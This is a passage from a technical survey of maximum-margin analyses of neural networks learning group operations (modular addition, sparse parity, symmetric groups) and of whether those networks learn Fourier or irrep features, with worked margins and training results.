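Two neurons are enough for each product, because (x+y)²z − (x−y)²z = 4xyz. For the first product, one neuron has phases (0°, 0°, 0°) for u, v and w, and the other has (0°, 180°, 180°). Both neurons satisfy the phase relation, and so do the pairs for the other three products. Each frequency uses 8 neurons, or 4(p−1) in total across all frequencies.

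With equal amplitudes at all frequencies, the score of answer c is proportional to the sum of cos_ζ(a+b−c) over ζ from 1 to (p−1)/2. This sum is (p−1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. The paper gives 0 for the wrong answers, which would make the gap (p−1)/2, but only the correct gap of p/2 gives the theorem's margin. The certificate is complete because every input pair (a, b) has the same margin and all wrong answers have the same score.

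This construction uses more neurons than it needs. Six per frequency are enough, with phases of 60k degrees in u, 240k in v and 300k in w for k = 0 to 5. The unwanted waves in the expansion of the squares then cancel, so the theorem holds for every width of at least 3(p−1).

To show that every maximum-margin network uses every frequency, Morwani and colleagues compare Fourier components on the two sides of one equation. The certificate forces the scores of such a network to have the form

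f(a, b)[c] = F(a, b) + γ* if c = a+b, and F(a, b) otherwise.

The part with γ* contains a wave in j(a+b−c) for every frequency j. The function F cannot supply or cancel these waves, since it doesn't depend on c. The squared terms u(a)²w(c) and v(b)²w(c) cannot either, since each depends on only one of the inputs a and b. The waves must therefore come from the product u(a)v(b)w(c), which for a neuron of frequency ζ contains only frequency ζ in each variable. So there must be a neuron of each frequency j. The waves also have equal strength, so the sum of λ³ over the neurons of a frequency must be the same for all frequencies, although the theorem does not state this.

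### Addition modulo 5

For p = 5, the construction has 16 neurons, 8 at frequency 1 and 8 at frequency 2. The maximum margin is √(2/27)/(4√5), about 0.0304. When the network's L2,3 norm is 1, each neuron's weight vector has length 0.397, and its weights are cosines of amplitude 0.145. The network's output is then 0.0243 for the right answer and −0.0061 for each wrong answer.

The frequency-1 and frequency-2 cosines sum to −0.5 for all four wrong values of c. If c differs from a+b by 1 in either direction, the frequency-1 cosine is 0.31 and the frequency-2 cosine is −0.81. If c differs by 2, the values swap. A network with 8 neurons of frequency 1 alone has the same average margin of 0.0304, but its smallest margin is only 0.0168, because two of the wrong answers score 0.31.

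### Solutions with a smaller margin

Morwani and colleagues construct a network that fits all the data without Fourier sparsity, using two neurons for each pair (a, b). Both neurons have a one-hot u at position a. The first also has a one-hot v at position b and a one-hot w at position a+b, and the second has the same v and w with their signs flipped. Together they raise the score of a+b for the input (a, b) and leave the scores for all other inputs unchanged. The network is a lookup table with 2p² neurons, and it can fit any table, whether or not it belongs to a group.

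The lookup network's margin is below the maximum because its one-hot vectors spread a fixed norm over every frequency, which lowers a cubic score. For p = 5, its margin is at most about 0.0154, half the maximum, even after we rescale w to the best length. The ratio of its margin to the maximum falls roughly as 1/√p as the modulus p grows.

Subtracting the mean from each one-hot vector in the lookup network gives a KKT point that is not a maximum. For p = 5, each vector then has one entry of 0.8 and four of −0.2. The network still fits every pair, all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers tie. For each neuron, the gradient of the average margin with respect to each of u, v and w is parallel to that vector. Gradient flow from this network therefore scales the weights up forever without changing their direction. The loss goes to zero, as in Lyu and Li's theorem, but the weights remain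 spread over all frequencies.

| Network at L2,3 norm 1 | Neurons, p = 5 | Margin, p = 5 | Neurons, p = 71 | Margin, p = 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies, equal strength | 16 | 0.0304 | 280 | 0.00046 |
| Lookup with means subtracted | 50 | 0.0215 | 10,082 | 0.000078 |
| Lookup | 50 | 0.0154 | 10,082 | 0.000076 |
| Frequency 1 only | 8 | 0.0168 | 8 | 0.0000018 |

Random initial weights would almost never point exactly in the direction of the lookup network with means subtracted. For p = 5 or more, moving some of a neuron's weight towards one frequency also raises its score, so small deviations would probably grow. The example shows that for modular addition, as for the networks of Vardi and colleagues, the first-order conditions alone don't imply Fourier features, but it doesn't show that training gets stuck at such points.

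### Training runs modulo 71

To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, where the theorem requires at least 280. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps with an L2,3 penalty of 10⁻⁴. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially once the answers are right, they doubled the learning rate ten times in the first 10,000 steps, from 0.05 to 51.2.

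The weight vectors had no dominant frequency at the start of training, but by the end each neuron's input weights had almost all their power at a single frequency. All 35 frequencies appeared, in nearly equal numbers of neurons, although the theorem fixes only the total strength at each frequency, not the number of neurons. The normalized margin rose and levelled off at the predicted maximum of 0.00046. The paper shows this agreement as a curve and doesn't quantify the remaining difference.

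This is good evidence that gradient descent can get close to the global optimum here, which none of the general theorems guarantees. It is weaker evidence that training tends to produce Fourier features rather than memorization, because the network has 500 neurons, too few for a lookup table that uses 10,082. The penalty also used the norm that the theorem covers, and the theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks or the ordinary L2 norm.

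The prediction that every frequency appears contrasts with the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used 5 of 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113. A calculation with the quadratic network suggests how a few frequencies can achieve a large share of the maximum margin. At a fixed L2,3 norm, adding frequencies lowers the score of the best wrong answer without changing the average lead over the wrong answers. If all the frequencies in use have equal strength, a single frequency modulo 113 gives 0.15% of the maximum margin and the transformer's five give 48%, so adding the other 51 only about doubles the margin.

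*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports similar diminishing returns in trained networks with one hidden layer, where the average margin over the dataset grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of frequencies learned. The theorem, however, concerns the smallest margin.

### Sums of several inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the theorem to sums of k numbers modulo a prime. Each neuron now has k input vectors, and it raises the sum of its k input weights to the power k instead of squaring it:

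(u₁(a₁) + … + u_k(a_k))^k w(c).

The network is homogeneous of degree k+1, so the matching norm is L2,k+1, which sums the (k+1)-th powers of the neurons' lengths. With at least 2^(2k−2)(p−1) neurons, the maximum margin is

γ* = 2(k!) / ((2k+2)^((k+1)/2) (p−1) p^((k−1)/2)).

For k = 2, both formulas reduce to those of Morwani and colleagues. As in their result, each neuron uses one frequency, its k input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency appears in the network.

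The proof follows the same steps, and the width comes from the same kind of construction. The cosine of a₁ + … + a_k − c expands into 2^k products of k+1 sines and cosines. A product of k input factors is a signed sum of the k-th powers of ±x₁ ± … ± x_k, with one term for each choice of signs. Reversing all the signs gives the same term, so 2^(k−1) neurons are enough for each product, or 2^(2k−1) per frequency. Modulo 47, the required width is 184 for two inputs, 736 for three, 2,944 for four and 11,776 for five. Li and colleagues note that the bound may not be the tightest, and for k = 2 it is not, because the construction with six neurons per frequency uses fewer than the bound's eight.

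One experiment used a network with 2,944 neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 47 on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. The neurons converged to single frequencies, and all 23 frequencies appeared in similar numbers. Runs with three and five inputs gave similar results. The theorem assumes training on the full table, so these runs suggest that the predicted features also emerge from training on only half of it.

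Li and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on sums of two to five inputs. The delay between memorization and generalization became less pronounced with more inputs, which they connect to the greater width the theorem requires. This conclusion has less support because the effect of the number of inputs is hard to separate from that of the modulus and the amount of data. They reduced the modulus from 97 for two inputs to 5 for five to keep the datasets at roughly the same size, but the sizes still ranged from about 3,000 to 30,000 examples.

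The exponential width comes from the activation. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a network with sine activations that adds any fixed number of inputs with only 2p hidden units. Each neuron sums one angle per input and takes the sine of the total, which directly produces the wave that polynomial neurons have to build from products. The network gives the right answer a score of p and all others 0, so its margin is p. This construction shows that a large margin is achievable, but not that it is the largest possible. The margin also can't be compared with γ*, because a sine network is not homogeneous.

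### Margins on part of the table

Later margin results cover networks trained on only part of the addition table, so they can address generalization. But they characterize the networks' predictions and not the features the networks learn.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study the same quadratic network but measure its size by the largest absolute value of any weight, the L∞ norm. They chose this norm because other work links it to Adam, the optimizer in many experiments on grokking. If a network has a large enough margin on the training pairs relative to this norm, it also gets most unseen pairs right. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of training pairs needed grows as p^(5/3), so the share of the table needed shrinks as p^(−1/3).

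Early in training, by contrast, a network can behave like a kernel method, which is a linear model with fixed features. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that kernel methods that treat all the symbols alike need a constant fraction of the table as training data, however large p is. They explain grokking as the transition from this early phase to a large margin. Their result does not predict cosine features, because the theorem on Fourier features uses a different norm. They report in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's explicit solution.

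In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider ReLU networks and the Euclidean norm. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column, as in the multiplication table of a group. The network is trained on a fixed share of the entries, chosen at random. Gu and colleagues study the maximum-margin solutions, which are the weights with the smallest norm among all those that give the correct symbol a lead of at least 1 on these entries. There can be many such solutions, and they may give different answers on the unseen entries.

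For finite abelian groups, Gu and colleagues prove that, as the group grows, even the worst maximum-margin solution gets almost all unseen entries right with probability tending to 1. The proof uses the group's characters to build a network that fits the whole table at a known norm, so no maximum-margin solution can have a larger norm. When the visible entries are chosen at random, a network with a norm this small is very unlikely to fit all of them and still be wrong about many of the others. For a random Latin square, no method that uses only the visible entries can succeed, because they carry too little information about the rest.

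To separate the structure of the task from its notation, they randomly relabelled the inputs and answers of addition modulo 97, which hides the arithmetic but leaves the group intact. All 30 networks trained on such tables generalized, with a median accuracy of 100% on unseen entries. On 24 tables with no group structure, the networks fitted the training entries but got less than 0.14% of the unseen ones right. This is worse than the 1% or so expected from random guessing, because the networks could predict symbols already seen in the same row or column, which are always wrong in a Latin square.

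## Maximum-margin networks for sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, an input x consists of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner doesn't know which k bits matter. With n = 10 and k = 4, there are 210 possibilities. Morwani and colleagues find the maximum-margin networks for this task with the same certificate method they use for modular addition. The individual neurons in these networks don't compute irreps, although the label is an irrep of the group {±1}ⁿ.

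### The label as an irrep

The 2ⁿ inputs form a group under bit-by-bit multiplication, in which each element flips the signs of certain bits. The group is abelian, so all its irreps are one-dimensional. For a set S of bits, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits in S. Then χ_S(xy) = χ_S(x)χ_S(y), so χ_S is a representation. There are 2ⁿ sets of bits and 2ⁿ irreps, so these products are all the irreps, and the empty set gives the trivial one. Writing a function as a sum of products of bits is therefore the group Fourier transform, and the parity label has a single nonzero coefficient.

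Here the network receives n numbers, one per bit, instead of a one-hot vector with 2ⁿ entries, one per group element. A linear function of these n numbers can contain only the n single-bit irreps. When k ≥ 2, such a function is uncorrelated with the label, so the activation has to multiply the bits together.

### The theorem

The network has m neurons and no biases. Each neuron has a vector u of n input weights and a vector w of two output weights, one for each label:

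f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ·x)^k wᵢ, with i running from 1 to m.

The power k matches the number of relevant bits. The network is homogeneous of degree k+1, so the matching norm is L2,k+1. Theorem 8 of Morwani and colleagues says that if m is at least 2^(k−1), the maximum margin on the full set of inputs is

γ* = k! √(2/(k+1)^(k+1)).

In every network that reaches this margin, each nonzero neuron satisfies three conditions:

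- Its input weights are zero on all irrelevant bits, and on the relevant bits they all have the same absolute value, which equals the length of w.
- Its two output weights are equal and opposite.
- The output weight for the label +1 has the same sign as the product of the k relevant input weights.

To see where these conditions come from, consider the average lead that one neuron gives the right label. If we expand (u·x)^k and multiply by the label, every term averages to zero except those that contain each relevant bit exactly once. There are k! of these, so the average lead is

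√2 k! β Π u(j), with the product over the relevant bits j,

where β is the part of w along the direction (1, −1)/√2. At a fixed total length, a product of k+1 numbers is largest when they all have the same size, here 1/√(k+1), and any weight on an irrelevant bit is wasted.

The best neurons must combine so that every input has the same margin. One way to do this is to use one neuron for each choice of signs for the k relevant weights, with an output sign equal to the product of those signs. Any unwanted term in the expansion lacks at least one relevant bit. Two neurons that differ only in the sign of the weight on that bit have the same term but opposite output signs, so their terms cancel, and only the product of all k bits remains. Reversing all k signs gives a neuron with the same output, so 2^(k−1) neurons are enough.

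No smaller network can reach this margin, although the theorem does not say so. On the inputs, the k-th power contains 2^(k−1) − 1 unwanted products of relevant bits, counting the constant when k is even. Each product gives one equation for the total strengths of the 2^(k−1) sign patterns. The equations are independent because the products are orthogonal, and their only solution makes all patterns equally strong.

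### Two relevant bits

For k = 2, the construction has two neurons and uses the difference of squares

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

At L2,3 norm 1, each neuron has length 2^(−1/3), or 0.794. Its two relevant input weights have absolute value 0.458 and its two output weights have absolute value 0.324. The table shows how much each neuron adds to the score of the label +1. The score of the label −1 is always the negative of the score of +1.

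| x₁, x₂ | Label | Neuron with weights (+, +) | Neuron with weights (+, −) | Score of +1 | Lead of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0 | 0.272 | 0.544 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.272 | −0.272 | 0.544 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.272 | −0.272 | 0.544 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0 | 0.272 | 0.544 |

The formula gives the same margin, 2√(2/27) ≈ 0.544. A network with only the first neuron, rescaled to norm 1, has a lead of 1.089 when the label is +1 and 0 when it is −1. Its average lead is also 0.544, but its margin is zero.

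### Irreps in the output but not in the neurons

Neither the weights nor the output of a neuron in this network is a single irrep. Since (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, the first neuron contains the trivial irrep as strongly as the wanted one. The mixture is worse for larger k. On four bits,

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)⁴ = 40 + 32 (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄) + 24 x₁x₂x₃x₄,

so the wanted irrep accounts for only about 7% of the neuron's mean squared output. The network's output is a pure irrep because the other terms cancel among its eight neurons.

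In modular addition, a neuron's output also contains unwanted waves that other neurons cancel. But each of its three weight vectors is a cosine at one frequency, so a Fourier transform of one neuron's weights reveals the feature. For parity, u·x is a function on the group that contains k irreps in equal strength. These irreps are the k relevant bits, and none of them is the irrep that the network computes.

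The difference comes from the scores that maximum-margin neurons maximize. The trilinear score for group composition has one term per irrep, and a neuron maximizes it by putting all its weight in one term. The score for parity is a single term that multiplies weights at k different irreps, so a neuron maximizes it by spreading its weight equally among them. In both tasks, the group permutes the neurons. For example, flipping the sign of x₂ swaps the two neurons in the table.

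### Training on ten bits

Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem with n = 10 and k = 4. They trained a network of 40 neurons with fourth-power activations, five times the required width, for 30,000 steps of gradient descent with an L2,5 penalty of 10⁻³. The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum of 24√(2/3125) ≈ 0.607. The neurons with the largest norms had the predicted form, with equal weights on the four relevant bits and almost none on the other six. As with modular addition, the penalty used the theorem's norm and the activation's power matched k, so the run doesn't show what happens when the network's designer doesn't know k.

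### When the power does not match

The network can't represent the label if the power is smaller than k. It also can't if one of them is odd and the other even, because without biases the network produces only products whose number of bits is odd when the power is odd and even when it is even. The appendix of the paper calls the network in the ten-bit experiment quadratic, which must be a mistake, because a sum of squares contains no products of four bits.

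A power that is too large by an even number can represent the label, but the best weights change. Suppose that k = 2 and the activation is the fourth power. The average of (u·x)⁴x₁x₂ is

4u₁u₂(u₁² + u₂² + 3q),

where q is the sum of the squared weights on the irrelevant bits. At a fixed length of u, this is largest when q is a quarter of the squared length, and it is then 12.5% higher than with q = 0. Irrelevant bits help because their squares are always 1. Copies of this neuron with every combination of sign flips add up to an exact multiple of x₁x₂, so the certificate works again. With enough neurons and at least one irrelevant bit, every maximum-margin network now has weights on irrelevant bits. The theorem's most intuitive conclusion, that the network ignores bits that don't matter, therefore depends on the match between the power and k.

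The ReLU, the most common activation in practice, is not a power. For two bits it leads to the same directions as the square, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2x₁x₂.

For an odd k of 3 or more, a ReLU network needs biases, because without them it computes a linear function plus a function that doesn't change when all bits flip. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) show in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that k + 1 ReLU neurons with biases are enough for any parity. Each neuron receives the same sum s of the relevant bits, and only the biases differ. For k = 2, one such network is ReLU(s+3) − 2ReLU(s+2) + 2ReLU(s). It has no opposing sign patterns, so a network can compute parity without them.

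### How gradient descent finds the relevant bits

The maximum margin depends on k but not on n, while the difficulty of finding the relevant bits grows quickly with n. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explained how stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, can still find them. Suppose a ReLU neuron whose n input weights all equal 1 is trained to correlate with the label. Its gradient at bit i is, up to sign, the average of χ_S(x)xᵢ over all inputs, counting inputs whose bits have a negative sum as zero. The product χ_S(x)xᵢ contains k−1 bits if i is relevant, because xᵢ cancels, and k+1 bits otherwise. These averages are half the Fourier coefficients of the majority function, which are larger in size for k−1 bits than for k+1. With n = 5 and k = 2, the gradient has size 3/16 at the relevant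 bits and 1/16 at the others.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. They prove that for even k, SGD can train a ReLU network whose width doesn't depend on n to learn any parity of k bits, if the initial weights are ±1 and each batch has on the order of n^k examples, up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments with n up to 30 and k up to 4, ReLU networks and networks with k-th-power activations also succeeded with ordinary random initial weights and small batches. The ReLU networks typically showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, but wide networks with k-th-power activations had no such plateau.

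*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows how extra width can replace precise gradients. If each neuron depends on only s of the n inputs, the useful coefficient shrinks as s^(−(k−1)/2) instead of n^(−(k−1)/2), but the network needs more neurons to cover all possible sets. At the extreme, a network with one feature for each product of k−1 bits can find the parity from a gradient of constant precision, at a width of order n^(k−1). These features are themselves irreps, unlike those of the maximum-margin network.

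Both approaches become impractical when k is large. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for any fixed parity, including the product of all n bits, gradient descent with added Gaussian noise on a ReLU network needs exponentially many steps in k to make meaningful progress. The classical lower bounds prove only that each algorithm fails on some parity. An earlier result by Abbe and Boix-Adsera covers certain fixed parities, such as those of half the bits, but not the product of all n bits. The proof by Shoshani and Shamir assumes a linear loss and Gaussian initial weights, and its constants are so large that, with noise of variance 1, the bound covers only parities of more than a thousand bits. Still, it shows that a wide-margin network can exist that training doesn't find.

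*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports failures at much smaller sizes in experiments where half the bits are relevant. Ordinary feedforward networks learned larger parities with more data. Transformers were more robust to noisy labels but did poorly on large parities, and with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could lower their accuracy. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

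### Does training reach the maximum-margin features?

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that training with k-th-power activations finds nearly the same pattern of input weights as in Theorem 8. They use sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient and ignores small gradients. If a neuron's output sign matches the product of its relevant weights' signs, those weights keep their initial values while the others decay. Otherwise, all the neuron's weights decay. The surviving neurons cover all 2^k sign patterns almost equally. The method needs about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches a lower bound for algorithms that learn from noisy averages over the data.

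This result explains why the irrelevant weights vanish, but it explains less well why the relevant ones are equal in size. All weights start at ±1, and the relevant ones never change in surviving neurons, so their equal size comes from the initialization. Kou and colleagues consider the result difficult to extend to ReLU.

For ReLU networks, the most detailed results concern XOR, the case k = 2. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) states that the guarantee of Wei and colleagues for noisy training at infinite width applies to this case. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) analyzes the more standard procedure of training both layers together with SGD on the logistic loss. In a maximum-margin ReLU network for XOR, every neuron's input weights point along (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or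 (−1, 1) on the two relevant bits and are zero elsewhere. Glasgow proves that training amplifies these directions.

While the network's outputs are small, each neuron evolves almost independently. The component of its input weights along the direction that matches its output sign grows exponentially. Once this component is large, the neuron's output weight grows too, which makes its input weights grow faster. A small fraction of neurons can therefore come to dominate the network's output. With a number of examples proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors, the loss on new inputs tends to zero as n grows. Methods with fixed features, such as the neural tangent kernel, need about n² examples. Glasgow's theorem guarantees a small loss but not convergence to the exact maximum margin.

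Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extend the analysis to inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, where the label depends on the sign of x₁x₂. Some inputs then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the labels, so no network can have a positive margin on all of them. The neurons still gather around the same four directions, in groups of nearly equal strength. The early growth of individual neurons can explain these directions, but a maximum-margin argument can't. The bound on the loss is weak because it falls only as 1/√(log log n), which is still 0.62 for a million inputs.

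## Maximum-margin networks for symmetric groups

The irreps of a non-abelian group have different dimensions, which complicates the margin argument. Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to groups whose irreps are all real, which include every symmetric group Sₙ, the group of permutations of n objects. The extended theorem also predicts one irrep per neuron, but it requires a condition on the characters that holds for S₃, S₄ and S₅ and fails for S₆.

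### The theorem

Theorem 9 of Morwani and colleagues concerns the quadratic network, trained on the full multiplication table of a group G with real irreps. In the formulas below, Σ runs over the non-trivial irreps, d is an irrep's dimension and χ its character. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons.
- The sum Σ d^1.5 χ(C) is negative for every conjugacy class C except that of the identity.

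The largest L2,3 margin is then

γ* = 2 / (3 √(3|G|) Σ d^2.5).

In every network that reaches this margin, the vectors u, v and w of each nonzero neuron lie in a single non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

S3 has non-trivial irreps of dimensions 1 and 2, so the required width is 2(1 + 8) = 18. The sum Σ d^2.5 is 1 + 5.66 = 6.66, so the maximum margin is 2/(3√18 × 6.66), or about 0.0236.

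The width comes from an explicit network that computes the character χ(abc⁻¹) of each irrep. For an irrep ρ of dimension d, this character is a sum of d³ products, each with one entry from ρ(a), one from ρ(b) and one from ρ(c), and each product takes two neurons. If each irrep's output has strength d, the total score of c is proportional to Σ d χ(abc⁻¹), which is |G| − 1 for the right answer and −1 for every wrong one. On S3 these scores are 5 and −1, or 0.0197 and −0.0039 when the network is scaled to norm 1. The two-dimensional irrep alone would give a margin of 0.0185, and the sign irrep alone a margin of zero.

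### Why wrong answers need unequal weights

To prove this network is optimal, we need to weight the wrong answers so that all its neurons have the same score. Equal weights don't work on S3, where the best sign neuron scores 2.45 and the best neuron in the two-dimensional irrep scores only 1.73.

Morwani and colleagues therefore let the weight τ of a wrong answer c depend on the conjugacy class of abc⁻¹. The best average lead from a neuron in a given irrep is then proportional to

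(1/√d) (1 − Σ τ(g) χ(g)/d), where this sum runs over all g other than the identity.

For all irreps to tie, the bracket must be proportional to √d. Because characters are orthogonal, only one set of weights achieves this:

τ(C) = −Σ d^1.5 χ(C) / Σ d^2.5.

The theorem's second assumption is that these weights are positive. (Lemma 19 in the paper's appendix omits the minus sign, but its proof includes it.) A negative weight would invalidate the certificate, because a weighted average of the wrong scores could then exceed the highest of them.

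On S3 the sum Σ d^1.5 χ(C) is −1 for swaps and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for three-cycles. Each of the three wrong answers for which abc⁻¹ is a swap has weight 0.150, and each of the two for which it is a three-cycle has weight 0.275, compared with 0.2 under equal weighting. The extra weight is on the three-cycles, where the sign irrep has the same value as on the right answer. The unequal weights multiply the sign neuron's score by 0.90 and the two-dimensional irrep's by 1.27, whereas equal weights would multiply both by 1.2. With the unequal weights, both scores are 2.21.

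The proof that every irrep appears follows the one for modular addition. The certificate also fixes how strongly each irrep appears, though this is not part of the theorem. The sum of the cubed lengths of an irrep's neurons must be proportional to d^2.5, where d is the irrep's dimension. The sign irrep has 15% of the network's total on S3 but only 0.4% on S5, where the six-dimensional irrep has 33%.

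### Why the condition fails for S6

For a symmetric group, only even permutations can violate the condition. Multiplying an irrep by the sign gives an irrep of the same dimension with the opposite character on odd permutations, so their terms cancel in the sum for each odd class. The sign irrep's term does not cancel, because its partner is the trivial irrep, which the sum leaves out, so the sum for every odd class is −1.

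S5 satisfies the condition only narrowly. On its 5-cycles, the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.70 = −0.30. The non-trivial irreps of S6 have dimensions 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 16. On 5-cycles, the sign irrep has character 1, the two nine-dimensional irreps have −1, the sixteen-dimensional irrep has 1 and the others have 0. The sum is

1 − 27 − 27 + 64 = 11.

The condition also fails on products of a 4-cycle and a disjoint swap, where the sum is about 10.3.

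Dihedral groups of every size satisfy the condition, so a group's size alone does not make it fail. The alternating group A5, which consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects, violates the condition because the sum on products of two swaps is −5.20 − 5.20 + 11.18 = 0.79.

### What survives in general

Appendix I.2 of the paper describes how to find a certificate when the condition fails. One chooses some of the irreps and an equal number of conjugacy classes, then solves two sets of linear equations. The first gives weights for the wrong answers that make the selected irreps tie, and the second gives strengths for the irreps that make the selected wrong answers tie. The solution certifies a maximum if all weights and strengths are non-negative, no omitted irrep does better than the selected ones, and no omitted wrong answer scores higher than the selected ones. Each neuron still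 uses a single irrep, but the network may omit some irreps.

Morwani and colleagues do not show that a suitable choice always exists, but we can see that some certificate exists by treating the problem as a two-player game. One player picks an irrep, the other picks a conjugacy class C of wrong answers, and the first player receives (d − χ(C))/d^1.5, which is proportional to the irrep's lead over that class at a fixed norm. By the minimax theorem, both players have optimal mixed strategies. The first player's strategy gives the strengths of the irreps, and the second player's gives the weights of the wrong answers.

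For S6, one optimal network adds three times the characters of the four five-dimensional irreps to the characters of the two ten-dimensional irreps. Its unscaled scores are as follows.

| Type of permutation abc⁻¹ | Score | Share of the weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (right answer) | 80 | – |
| Two disjoint swaps | 8 | 84.5% |
| One 3-cycle | 8 | 7.8% |
| Two disjoint 3-cycles | 8 | 7.8% |
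| 4-cycle and disjoint swap | −12 | 0 |
| 5-cycle or any odd permutation | 0 | 0 |

With these weights, the five- and ten-dimensional irreps tie and all others do worse. Every maximum-margin network for S6 therefore omits the sign irrep, both nine-dimensional irreps and the sixteen-dimensional one. Its margin is about 0.0000073, which is 20% larger than the formula in Theorem 9 gives. The network with all irreps has a smaller margin because it uses part of its norm to give every wrong answer the same score, including answers such as the 5-cycles, which already score well below the correct answer with fewer irreps.

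The same calculation for A5 gives networks that use the two three-dimensional irreps and the four-dimensional one, but not the five-dimensional one. Whether every irrep is predicted to appear therefore depends on the group, but the prediction of one irrep per neuron holds for every group with real irreps.

### Training on S3, S4 and S5

Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks on the full tables of the three groups, with cross-entropy and a small L2,3 penalty. All three networks were wider than the theorem requires but too narrow to implement the lookup table that uses two neurons per pair.

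| Group | Required width | Maximum margin | Trained width | Neurons in a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 18 | 0.0236 | 30 | 72 |
| S4 | 126 | 0.00208 | 200 | 1,152 |
| S5 | 1,190 | 0.000133 | 2,000 | 28,800 |

Training on S3 and S4 took 50,000 steps of gradient descent, with a penalty of 10⁻⁷ and a learning rate raised in stages from 0.05 to 1,638. Training on S5 took 75,000 steps on batches of 1,000 pairs, with a penalty of 10⁻⁵ and a final learning rate of 12.8. In each case, the normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. Each neuron's weights were spread over the irreps at the start of training and concentrated on one by the end. Irreps of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the explicit network.

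These runs support the theorem where its condition holds, but they do not test the more surprising prediction that networks for groups such as A5 or S6 should leave out certain irreps.

The experiments also do not test the rank of the Fourier matrices within an irrep, because they measured only how much of each weight vector lay in each irrep. The best neurons have matrices of rank one, but Theorem 9 states only that the weights lie in the irrep. On S3, this allows any 2 × 2 matrix, which has four free parameters, whereas a matrix of rank one has three.

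A separate margin theorem covers addition modulo an odd number, but no margin theorem covers non-abelian groups with complex or quaternionic irreps. The results on training dynamics by He et al. and Marchetti et al. apply to arbitrary finite groups.

### Operations other than the product

*Learning words in groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) studies operations defined by words, which are expressions that combine a, b and their inverses in any order, such as aba⁻¹ or a²b. Its theorems concern which irreps an operation involves and how wide a network must be to compute it exactly. The paper uses squared loss and proves nothing about margins, although Jeong and colleagues list it among margin analyses.

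The analysis treats an operation as a three-dimensional array whose entry at (a, b, c) is 1 if c is the correct answer for (a, b) and 0 otherwise. The rank of the array is the smallest number of products u(a)v(b)w(c) that add up to it. In a simplified network, the Hadamard model, each neuron computes one such product, so the rank is the minimum width the network needs. A quadratic network needs at most twice as many neurons, since two of them can compute one product.

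For the product ab, all three vectors can stay in the same irrep, but other words mix irreps within a neuron. For aba, entry (i, l) of ρ(aba) is a sum of terms ρ_ij(a) ρ_jk(b) ρ_kl(a), in which two factors depend on a. On S3, the square of the top-left entry of the two-dimensional irrep takes the values 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1, 1/4, 1/4. The square equals half the constant function 1 plus half the entry itself, so the vector u combines two irreps, while v and w each need only one.

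Shutman and colleagues prove that an irrep can appear in u only if it occurs in the kth tensor power of the output's irrep, where k is the number of times a or a⁻¹ appears in the word. The same rule applies to v and b. They pair complex irreps with their conjugates to keep the weights real. The rule excludes many combinations and so bounds the rank. For aba on S3, the output's sign depends only on b, and the bound is 2 + 16 = 18, compared with 36 for a table of all pairs. For every word and group, the rank is at most |G|(|G| − 1) + 1.

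The bound is much lower in some cases, but it can still be far from tight. For a²b, it is 52 on the 16 symmetries of an octagon and 342 on S4, yet trained Hadamard networks fitted these tables with losses below 10⁻⁶ using only 32 and 64 neurons, respectively. Their weights mostly followed the predicted pattern, with u spread over several irreps when a appeared twice. Neurons are therefore confined to one irrep for the group product, but not for every operation on a group.

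Shutman and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer networks on 50% to 80% of the table for three groups and several words, with 20 runs per setting. At least one run in every setting reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, and each setting's median accuracy was between 92% and 100%. Some runs generalized late, as in grokking.

### Fewer neurons for the product

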